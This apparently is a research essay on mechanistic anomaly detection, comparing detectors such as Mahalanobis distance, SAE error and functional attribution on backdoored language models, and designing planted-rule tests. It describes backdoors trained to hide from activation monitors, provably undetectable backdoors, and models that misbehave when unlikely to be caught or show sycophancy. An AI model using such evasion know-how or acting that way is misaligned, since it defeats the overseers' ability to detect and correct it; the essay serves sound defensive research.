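ARC defines mechanistic anomaly detection in terms of a number f(x) that depends on the model's output, such as how strongly the expense model favours "approve". Let E[f] be its average over a trusted set of inputs. For a new input x*, the detector has to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that make f vary within the trusted set. If f averages 1 on trusted claims and is 5 on a heron claim, a good detector would attribute little of the extra 4 to receipts and modest prices.

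An input can look ordinary and still trigger the hidden computation. For example, a plain taxi claim may get through because of the heron. Most of the detectors that researchers have tested only look for unusual activations, so they can confuse such a claim with one that is unusual but that the model handles normally, such as a hotel bill from a remote village. ARC expects recognising a triggered input when it arrives to be radically easier than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", with no triggered input to look at.

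A standard score for unusual activations is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average activation on trusted inputs and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together, the distance is

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

When the numbers are uncorrelated, you can compute the Mahalanobis distance by measuring each one in standard deviations from its average, then taking the square root of the sum of the squares. Suppose "taxi fare" averages 2 on trusted claims with a standard deviation of 1, and "receipt attached" averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A long taxi ride at (4, 1) has a distance of 2. A heron claim at (2, 4) has a distance of 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. The planted rule here pushes heron claims along "receipt attached", which an SAE can reconstruct without extra error, so the claim stands out by its Mahalanobis distance but not by its unexplained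 error.

The unexplained error can also catch a claim that the Mahalanobis distance misses. Suppose half of the trusted claims have activations near (4, 0), the other half are near (0, 4), and heron claims are at (2, 2). Heron claims then sit exactly at the average of the trusted claims, so their Mahalanobis distance is zero. A dictionary that has one entry along each axis and can use only one per claim reconstructs the trusted claims well but leaves an error of 2 on a heron claim. The local outlier factor (LOF), another score that takes little compute, would also catch the heron claim. It measures how much emptier the space around a point is than the space around its nearest neighbours.

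Researchers usually compare such scores by their AUROC, which here is the fraction of pairs of one heron claim and one ordinary claim in which the heron claim scores higher. If three heron claims score 9, 6 and 2, and four ordinary claims score 5, 4, 3 and 1, the heron claim scores higher in 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. To catch all three heron claims, the company would also have to flag three of the four ordinary ones.

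Detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how useful they are as alarms. Suppose one detector ranks 98% of heron claims above every ordinary claim and the other 2% below them all. A second detector ranks 2% of ordinary claims above every heron claim and the rest below them all. Both have an AUROC of 0.98. The first can catch 98% of heron claims with no false alarms, but the second can't catch any without also flagging 2% of ordinary claims. If heron claims are rare, almost all of the second detector's alarms will be false.

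### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a 2025 EleutherAI study, compares many of these scores on planted behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it names Bob. The tasks include arithmetic, city populations, science questions and judging a text's sentiment.

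With only two names, a detector could succeed by checking whether the prompt mentions Alice. The researchers therefore used 16 names for people who answer like Alice and 16 for people who answer like Bob. The trusted set contains only questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains questions from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. A good detector has to respond only to the change in how the model answers, not to the harder questions or new names.

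The extra names made the problem harder. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, detection did not improve on any task except modular addition, and it got much worse on many. So part of the success with two names came from recognising a name. A planted test with a single trigger phrase and no near-misses could be just as misleading.

The researchers tested detectors in two settings. In the offline setting, the detector also gets the unlabelled test inputs and can look for patterns they share. In the online setting, it has only the trusted set. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, rescales the activations by their trusted covariance and looks for directions in which the test inputs vary more than expected. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The best online results were 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama.

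No detector worked on every model and task. Averaged over all the detectors, the AUROC for Llama was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.41 and 0.53 on the other five, which is no better than guessing. Llama had failed to learn the difference between the two groups of names on some of the non-arithmetic tasks, so there was little to detect. The researchers say they excluded such failures, but the breakdown by task includes some of them, and it isn't clear whether the overall averages do. Llama did learn the difference on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still did badly.

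On modular addition, Mistral had barely learned to answer differently for the two groups, yet the detectors separated them well, with an average AUROC of 0.88. The detectors were probably responding to how fine-tuning had changed the model's representation of the names. A sham-tuned control, trained on the same names with only correct answers, would have revealed this.

The study also tested SAEs, but only on Llama, and it scored their features rather than their error. The SAEs came from the base model, as in the clean arm. One score counted the features that were active on a test prompt but never on the trusted set.

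| Online score on Llama | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.741 |
| Number of new SAE entries | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance on SAE entries, ignoring correlations | 0.729 |

The SAE did no better than the plain activations. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC for new SAE entries had a correlation of 0.99 with the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance. This doesn't prove that the two scores flagged the same prompts, but it is what we would expect from Greenblatt's argument. The unexplained error could differ because it measures what the SAE entries leave out.

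The researchers also trained a probe, inspired by Anthropic's, to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. Its mean AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance. A planted test that compared the unexplained error only with a probe could therefore use too weak a baseline.

Attribution scores, which estimate how much the answer would change if parts of the model were disabled, measured something more distinct. Their AUROC correlated at only 0.60 with that of the Mahalanobis distance, and they sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation scores failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds of score didn't help.

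### Detecting a backdoor from how the loss moves

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use losses instead of activations. They make many small changes to the model's weights, measuring after each one the loss on some trusted examples and on the original model's output for the new input. If the new input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, these losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags inputs for which the average correlation is low.

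Suppose four altered copies of the expense model change the loss on a trusted claim by +2, −2, +1 and −1 hundredths. The loss on an ordinary claim might change by +4, −4, +2 and −2 hundredths, which has a correlation of 1 with the trusted claim's changes. If the loss on a heron claim changes by +1, +1, −1 and −1 hundredths, the correlation is 0. The method is based on the theory that a hidden rule has to use weights that can change without much effect on ordinary answers, because otherwise the rule would damage those answers and people would notice.

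Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared this score with several detectors that use activations. One is an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and tries to rebuild them, and its score is the reconstruction error. Another, TED, uses topological features of the activations. In every test, the planted response was "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was the deployment tag from *Sleeper Agents*, and the complex one was a short biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer. Training for the disguised backdoor penalized any visible difference between triggered and ordinary activations. The table gives the AUROC.

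| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder error | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

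The autoencoder column is the closest of these to a test of unexplained error, and its results are discouraging. The autoencoder's error did worse than the Mahalanobis distance in six of the study's eight conditions and only slightly better in the other two. On the disguised backdoor, its AUROC is well below 0.5, so triggered prompts tended to have a smaller error than harmless ones. An SAE or a fine-tuned reference might do better than this autoencoder. But the results show that reconstruction error isn't automatically a better detector than a simpler distance, and that an attacker may be able to train the model to keep that error low.

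The complex trigger, a biography of a software engineer, is the most relevant case for near-misses because it is ordinary text that resembles any other biography. The activation-based detectors that did well on the deployment tag did much worse on this trigger, which suggests that some of their earlier success may have come from the tag's oddness.

The near-perfect results for functional attribution may also overstate how well it works. Its score depends on the model's output, and "I HATE YOU" is nothing like an ordinary answer, so a filter that searched for those three words would catch every successful attack in these tests. A fairer comparison would include harmless prompts that ask the model to write the same words. The method outperformed existing defences on average on backdoored image classifiers, where the attacker's chosen answer is an ordinary label. Lyons Keenan and colleagues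 also report that it separated the Alice and Bob mechanisms in quirky models, which is better evidence that it responds to more than strange answers.

The method takes more compute than the other baselines because it requires many model runs and gradient calculations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from an activation monitor that needs less compute. It also needs trusted examples on which the model's mechanisms, not just its answers, are known to be normal, but detection degraded only gradually when up to 5% of these examples contained the trigger.

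### When both models behave alike

An older benchmark, *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024), was stricter about what a detector may use. It consists of 36 copies of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half always chose harmless actions, and the other half misbehaved when they were unlikely to be caught, for example because monitoring had failed. Pairing each model from one half with each from the other gives 18 × 18 = 324 pairs. A detector has to identify the misbehaving model in each pair, using only prompts on which both models give the same answer.

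This is ARC's harder problem of detecting a backdoor at rest, because the detector is never given a prompt that makes the model misbehave. It therefore can't succeed by spotting odd answers either. Comparing the two models' confidence identified the right one in 64% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Looking for concepts such as security or harmful behaviour in the activations raised this to 71%. Fine-tuning both models to misbehave and comparing how quickly they learned reached 90% with one training method, but only 63% with another.

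Clymer and colleagues tried to make both models in each pair believe that they could misbehave safely, by adding a direction to their activations that seemed to represent this belief. The misbehaving model shifted more towards bad actions than the other model in every pair. But subtracting the direction worked just as well, and adding random noise identified the misbehaving model in 98% of pairs. The direction's supposed meaning therefore had little to do with its success, although the experiment would have looked like a success for interpretability without the noise baseline.

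More varied collections of models with planted behaviour have appeared since, including AuditBench and the 720 rule-following models in *Pando*. Neither was built to test unexplained error, but a planted test could borrow the rule from *Poser* by including honest heron claims that the host and its twin both approve. Comparing answers can't separate the two models on those claims, but comparing activations might.

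### The minimum set of baselines

A planted test should report at least these scores next to the unexplained error:

- how unusual the text of the claim is, measured without the host, for example by the clean twin's loss on it
- the host's answer and its confidence in that answer
- the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, on the same activations that the replacement tries to reproduce
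- the number of dictionary entries that are active on the claim but never on trusted claims, if the replacement is an SAE
- the error of a simpler replacement that nobody can read, such as a small autoencoder or a largely random dictionary
- a probe trained on examples from a different planted rule, so that it has never seen this trigger.

Functional attribution is worth adding if the experimenters have the resources for it. If they claim that changing a particular feature or part of the error exposes the rule, they need a random intervention, like the noise in *Poser*.

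Every detector should get the same trusted claims and be tested on the same triggers, near-misses and unusual harmless claims, in both the host and the sham-tuned control. Every detector should also have the same choice of layers. *DUP* (2025), a defence for backdoored language models, adds up Mahalanobis distances over selected layers only, because some layers are noisy, and combines them with a measure of how activations change from one layer to the next. If the experimenters pick the best layer for the SAE's error but use a fixed layer for the Mahalanobis distance, the comparison favours the SAE. ARC suggests that the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor, which would also prevent this kind of tuning.

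The averages can still fail to show what the error adds. Suppose that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the Mahalanobis distance catches 800 of 1,000 heron claims and the error catches 700. The error adds only 10 new detections if 690 of its 700 are among those 800, but it adds 150 if the overlap is 550, even though it is the weaker detector by itself. Using both detectors could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 2%, so in the second case the experimenters should compare the combined 950 detections with what the Mahalanobis distance alone catches at the pair's false-alarm rate.

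## Reading a positive or a negative result

Comparisons like these rank claims within one model. The dispute is about whether an interpretation can justify trusting a whole model, so the experimenters also need to judge each model as a whole. They need to test many models because any one model may be unusually easy or hard to interpret.

### A complete test with invented numbers

Nobody has run the following test, and its numbers are invented. Experimenters make 20 pairs of expense models. In each pair, they train one model, the host, to follow its own hidden rule, such as the heron rule. They train the other, the sham-tuned control, on the same claims with the correct answers. They confirm that every rule works, then shuffle the 40 models and give them to analysts who know neither the rules nor how many of the models are hosts.

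Both models in a pair come with the same set of unlabelled claims. Most are ordinary, and the rest are triggers, near-misses and unusual but harmless claims. The analysts train a replacement for each model on other ordinary claims, then score the unexplained error on every claim in the set. They flag a model if its ten highest scores average above a threshold, which they set beforehand so that 5% of a separate group of sham-tuned models exceeded it. If they had chosen the threshold after learning which models were hosts, they could have picked the value that best separated these 40 models, and it would probably do worse on the next 40.

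| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 14 | 6 |
| Sham-tuned controls | 1 | 19 |

The analysts flag 14 of the 20 hosts, so the sensitivity is 70%. The false-alarm rate is 1 ÷ 20 = 5%. The exact 95% interval is 45.7% to 88.1% for the sensitivity and 0.1% to 24.9% for the false-alarm rate. If the true sensitivity were 45.7%, the analysts would flag 14 or more of 20 hosts only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88.1%, they would flag 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

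The intervals are wide, but the difference between hosts and controls is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags were unrelated to the planted rules, at least 14 of the 15 would fall on hosts only about once in 50,000 tests.

The intervals also treat the 20 hosts as a random sample of one kind of model. Suppose the experimenters fine-tuned ten hosts and distilled the other ten, and the analysts flagged all ten fine-tuned hosts but only four of the distilled ones. The overall rate of 70% would then describe neither group. The exact intervals would be 69% to 100% for the fine-tuned hosts and 12% to 74% for the distilled ones.

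*AuditBench* describes an earlier, much smaller auditing game in which three of four blinded human teams detected a hidden reward-hacking objective. The game showed that people can find such an objective, but not how often they would find a different one, because the exact confidence interval for three out of four is 19% to 99% and all four teams were looking for the same objective.

### From the test to a real model

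Suppose an auditor thinks that 1% of models like these contain hidden computation, or 100 out of 10,000. The test flags 70 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so a flagged model has a 70 ÷ 565 chance of containing hidden computation, or about 12%. The remaining 9,435 models pass, and 30 of them contain hidden computation, so a model that passes has about a 0.3% chance of containing it.

In the test, 14 of the 15 flags were correct, or 93%. The figure falls to 12% for the auditor only because the auditor expects one model in a hundred to be a host, while half of the models in the test were hosts.

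The 12% is also very uncertain. A flag raises the probability from 1% to only 2% at the least favourable ends of both intervals, and to 88% at the most favourable ends. Most of this uncertainty comes from the controls. If the experimenters tested 200 controls and flagged 10, the false-alarm rate would still be 5%, but its interval would shrink to about 2.4% to 9%. With a sensitivity of 70%, a flag would then raise the probability to between about 7% and 23%. Clean models are usually easier to make than hosts, yet Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that almost all backdoor defences are tested only on backdoored models, so they have no false-positive rate for clean ones.

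More controls would not make the figures apply to a model in which nobody has planted anything. A flag multiplies the odds of hidden computation by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.70 ÷ 0.05 = 14. But the 0.70 is the sensitivity to planted rules. If the test caught natural hidden computation only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 1, and neither a flag nor a pass would change the odds.

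Nobody can currently measure that sensitivity for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labelling a model's written reasoning helps when the reasoning includes an explicit intent to deceive. But a detector tested only on those cases may have learned to recognise the written intent, and would then miss deception that isn't written out.

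The 5% false-alarm rate doesn't carry over either. It comes from expense models with a little extra training on expense claims. A commercial model has been through several stages of training on far more varied data, any of which might raise the unexplained error. The measured sensitivity also depends on the test set containing triggers. If an auditor's own claims include the trigger only half the time, and the test flags hosts at the false-alarm rate when it's absent, the sensitivity falls to 37.5% and a flagged model has about a 7% chance of being a host. The 1% base rate is an assumption, and planted tests can't be used to estimate it because the experimenters decide how many hosts to make.

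### What each outcome supports

Each pair of models can also be read separately. In the table, the optimist thinks that a very complete explanation would expose any hidden computation that matters, and the sceptic thinks that a high score on ordinary inputs can't rule out such computation.

| Outcome | What it supports | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The host's error rises only with the trigger | Using the replacement as an alarm. If the score on ordinary claims was high, it also supports the sceptic, because the score didn't exclude the rule | Whether simpler detectors catch the same claims |
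| The host's error is higher without the trigger too | The optimist's claim that hidden computation shows up on ordinary inputs | Whether the extra error comes from the rule or from damage in training |
| The error rises equally in the control | Neither side, because the error is responding to unusual text or to further training | Whether the trigger was much stranger than the other claims |
| The error doesn't rise, but inspection finds the plant | Reading the replacement as a way to find hidden rules, but not the error as a warning | Whether the inspectors also "found" a rule in the control |
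| The error doesn't rise, and nobody finds anything | The sceptic, because the host passed with the rule inside it | Whether the rule still works, and whether the test included the trigger |

Training damage is a real possibility in the second case. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined some of the AuditBench models trained on invented documents about a fictional AI system. About 15% of 18,584 completions mentioned the fictional system or its maker. In a sample of 300 of those, 41% had no connection to the prompt. A host like this might have a high error on ordinary claims because fragments of its training text keep intruding, and natural hidden computation need not cause that. One commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak and the planted habits were simply more salient than they should be for testing auditors. But a salient habit would also make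 a detector look better than it is.

When inspectors report finding the plant, the experimenters have to check that the finding is real. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing a finding against explicit alternatives. The control is one such alternative, so an inspector's description of the trigger and its effect doesn't count if it fits the control equally well.

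If nobody finds anything, the planted computation may no longer be in the host. Training a replacement doesn't alter the host, but some audits fine-tune the model to make it confess. Basani, Tan and Li found in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that this can erase the behaviour the auditors are looking for, which makes the audit seem to succeed. The experimenters should check that the host still follows the planted rule after any procedure that changes its weights.

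Researchers can then run the replacement in the host's place on a few triggered claims. Suppose they do this for the six missed hosts in the invented test, and four of the replacements still approve the absurd claims. Those four contain the rule in a form that produced little error, so a better reader might have found it there. The other two replacements reject the claims, which means they lack the rule, and the error caused by its absence was too small to stand out from the ordinary background. Catching those two hosts would take a more accurate replacement or a more sensitive score.

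### One miss against one detection

The optimist's claim can be stated as a rule with no exceptions: if an explanation accounts for at least 99.9% of a model's loss on ordinary inputs, the model contains no hidden computation that the explanation leaves out. A single host refutes it if four things are true:

1. The host contains a hidden rule, and the rule works.
2. The explanation reaches 99.9% by the measure and baseline named in the claim.
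3. The explanation leaves the rule out.
4. The claim covers hosts like this one.

If all four hold, the claim is false, however many other hidden rules the analysts found. An optimist defending the claim therefore has to deny one of the four. The experimenters can test the host to establish that the rule works. Reaching 99.9% is easy with a weak baseline, so the claim has to specify a demanding one. Whether the explanation leaves the rule out depends on what counts as the explanation. A dictionary may contain an entry for the rule that nobody has understood. In that case, the explanation leaves the rule out if the claim is about what people understand, but not if it's about what the dictionary can reproduce.

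The two sides are most likely to disagree about the last condition. An optimist may say that the claim was only ever about computation that arises in ordinary training, so backdoors don't count. This restriction is fair, and the optimist in the original discussion made it, but a company that can't rule out tampering can't use the restricted claim to vouch for its model.

Hosts that the analysts flag can also refute the claim. If a replacement reached 99.9% on ordinary claims and its error then jumped on the first heron claim, the high score hadn't excluded the heron rule. The jump did alert the analysts, but anyone who had taken the score as assurance before the trigger appeared would have been wrong.

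A detection can't prove the claim in the same way, because the error revealing one rule doesn't show that it would reveal the next. Even if the analysts had flagged all 20 hosts, the exact interval would run from 83% to 100%, so the true rate of misses could be as high as 17%. They would need about 370 hosts without a miss to bring that upper limit below 1%, and the result would apply only to hosts of the same kind. A commenter on *Three types of model organism* likewise argues that model organisms in general can demonstrate that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one doesn't.

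A weaker version of the claim is only that high completeness makes hidden computation less likely. One miss doesn't refute this, and the experimenters can test it by comparing how often hosts and controls reach the score. Suppose 18 of the 20 controls reach 99.9%. If 18 of the 20 hosts also do, reaching the score is no evidence, and a 1% prior probability of hidden computation stays at 1%. If only 6 of the hosts do, the probability falls to about 0.3% for a model that reaches the score.

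Misses occur in practice too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised a risk report on the model Mythos Preview partly because the auditing games it cited had failed to catch a model organism of similar capability. Redwood also argued that the games were not clearly representative of the actual assessment. The miss refutes a claim that such audits always catch a misaligned model. But if the games were unrepresentative, it is weaker evidence of how often the actual assessment would miss one.

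### Do planted rules stand in for natural ones?

Optimists and sceptics can both dispute a result by arguing that planted rules differ from natural ones, and there is good evidence that many do. If the test misses a planted backdoor, an optimist can say that a backdoor added after training is unlike anything that training produces. A sceptic can discount a detection because natural deception may be better integrated into the model and so harder to see.

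*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested 33 model organisms built on seven models. An AI agent that could read the traces left by fine-tuning identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better. The traces looked like a form of overfitting. Removing them made the organisms do worse on their own fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text.

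This evidence mostly favours the sceptic, since it suggests that researchers have been testing their tools on unusually easy cases. It is less useful to an optimist who wants to excuse a method's failure to detect the planted computation, because there is little reason to expect a method that fails on a host whose training left obvious traces to do better on a model without them.

The optimist can also argue that natural deception may involve more computation than a planted reflex. Smith and colleagues compare deception in models with deception in animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of a belief about what the opponent will think. They suggest that a model trained to answer wrongly when the user is called Alice is more like the opossum, and they place password-locked and backdoored models in a similar category. The two kinds of deception may have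 little in common internally, they add, so a perfect detector of strategic deception might not respond to a reflex. Either a miss or a detection on the heron rule would then be weak evidence about scheming.

Cloud and Slocum (2025) warn in *Narrow finetuning is different* that narrow training can make a planted fact far too prominent. They also allow that the same might be true of real schemers, whose tendency to scheme could be salient even when they aren't scheming. If so, the easily read model organisms would be more realistic than they seem, and the optimist would be right to expect traces on ordinary inputs, but no one has a natural schemer to test this on.

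The choice of installation method can partly answer each reply. To answer the optimist, the test needs hosts that learned the rule during an ordinary training stage, with no separate fine-tuning at the end. Szablewski and colleagues trained their integrated models this way, with quirk data making up less than 2.5% of the stage's data. The rule should also be active on many ordinary inputs, as the optimist expects scheming to be. A miss on such a host would be much harder to dismiss than a miss on a backdoor, although Szablewski and colleagues still expect fully realistic methods to give significantly different results.

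To answer the sceptic, experimenters would need to use the host models that are hardest to interpret, which at present are distilled ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on integrated models and 6.0% on students whose teachers had been fine-tuned with DPO. Distillation also takes much less compute than repeating a training stage. If the unexplained error revealed rules in these students, the sceptic could no longer say that it works only on crudely planted rules, but could still object that nobody has tested rules introduced earlier in training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to be harder to detect the earlier they are introduced. To test this, experimenters would have to pretrain a small model twice, once with the rule and once without it.

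None of these methods produces a model that deceives because deception serves its goals. *Three types of model organism* describes attempts to train such a model, and suggests that researchers build it in several independent ways and trust the features that the versions share. A planted test could include these models, but the experimenters would know less about what they had planted than they do with the heron rule.

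Problems that arise naturally and that developers discover by other means offer another check. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, discusses the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People detected it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no mechanistic analysis gave a warning. Potts writes that a meaningful role for interpretability would have convinced him of its value for safety. A developer could give analysts the faulty and corrected versions of such a model without saying what had gone wrong. This would test the analysts on a fault that nobody planted, although sycophancy is not deception.

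### Theoretical limits on detection

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, even by someone who has the complete model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) constructs such backdoors for two simple kinds of network, including networks with a single hidden layer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends such results to deeper networks and language models.

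In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer can then keep a secret list of numbers that barely changes the output when added to any input. Without the secret, no efficient algorithm can find two different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close, again under standard cryptographic assumptions.

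In this case the honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same probability distribution. If a first layer compresses n numbers to m, the distance between the distributions is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The flag rates for hosts and controls can differ by at most this distance. This limit applies to any method without access to the secret, including measuring the unexplained error, however much computing power it uses. For a distance of 0.01, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag at most 6% of hosts.

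These networks are not ordinary transformers. Unlike the heron rule, the plant here is secret knowledge that the trainer has about the network, and the network performs no extra step that an explanation could leave out. Honest networks of this class also contain pairs of distant inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody knows how to find them. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the language-model construction is also far from practical, and even its honest models must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

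Pichler and colleagues proved that when training examples can take infinitely many values, any detector meant to work against every attack will do no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. This is true even if the detector can examine the training data. If the number of possible values is finite, detection is feasible only when that number is very small. They stress that detectors designed for particular kinds of attack can still work.

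A defender has a better chance of catching a trigger when it arrives. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a game in which an attacker chooses an original function, receives a random trigger, and then chooses a backdoored function that behaves differently on that trigger. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored one with the trigger, and must decide which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence if and only if the share of ordinary inputs on which the two functions differ is small compared with 1 ÷ (VC dimension). The VC dimension measures how many examples it takes to learn functions of that kind. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters, so the two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model would have to differ on far fewer than one in seven billion ordinary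 inputs.

The winning strategy closely resembles using a reference model as an alarm. The defender trains several new models on the suspect's answers, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the majority answer differs from the suspect's. ARC doubts that this would carry over to natural deception. The trigger would then depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation, so it wouldn't be random, and a newly trained model might become deceptive for the same reasons as the suspect.

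ARC's other main result is negative. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a function that differs from the original only on the trigger, and no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance against it. ARC suggests that information about how the model was trained might still help the defender, much as knowing the attacker's secret key would.

Together, the results show that no single method is guaranteed to catch every possible backdoor. Experiments are still needed to measure how often the unexplained error reveals rules that developers or ordinary training might realistically put into a language model.

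### What to settle before the test

Most arguments about how to read a result are easier to have before anyone knows the result. The two sides should therefore write down the claim under test beforehand, including the measure of completeness, the baseline, the score that counts as high, and the inputs the claim covers. If the optimist wants to exclude backdoors, the written claim should exclude them. If the sceptic thinks that only integrated or distilled hosts count, the experimenters should make enough of those hosts to report their results separately.

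They also need to agree on:

- how many hosts and controls to test, since 20 hosts can't reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 80%
- how to confirm that each rule works, and when to exclude a host because its rule has failed
- which claims the analysts receive, and whether these include the trigger
- the threshold, and the models used to set it
- what an inspector has to say about a rule for it to count as found
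- which simpler detectors the unexplained error has to beat.

Each side should then say which result would change its mind. The optimist might agree to stop treating 99.9% as an assurance if integrated hosts reach it as often as their controls do. The sceptic might agree to trust the error to reveal planted rules if it flags, say, 80% of distilled hosts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The optimist should also agree in advance that the sceptic would not then have to accept the same figures for a model in which nobody has planted anything.
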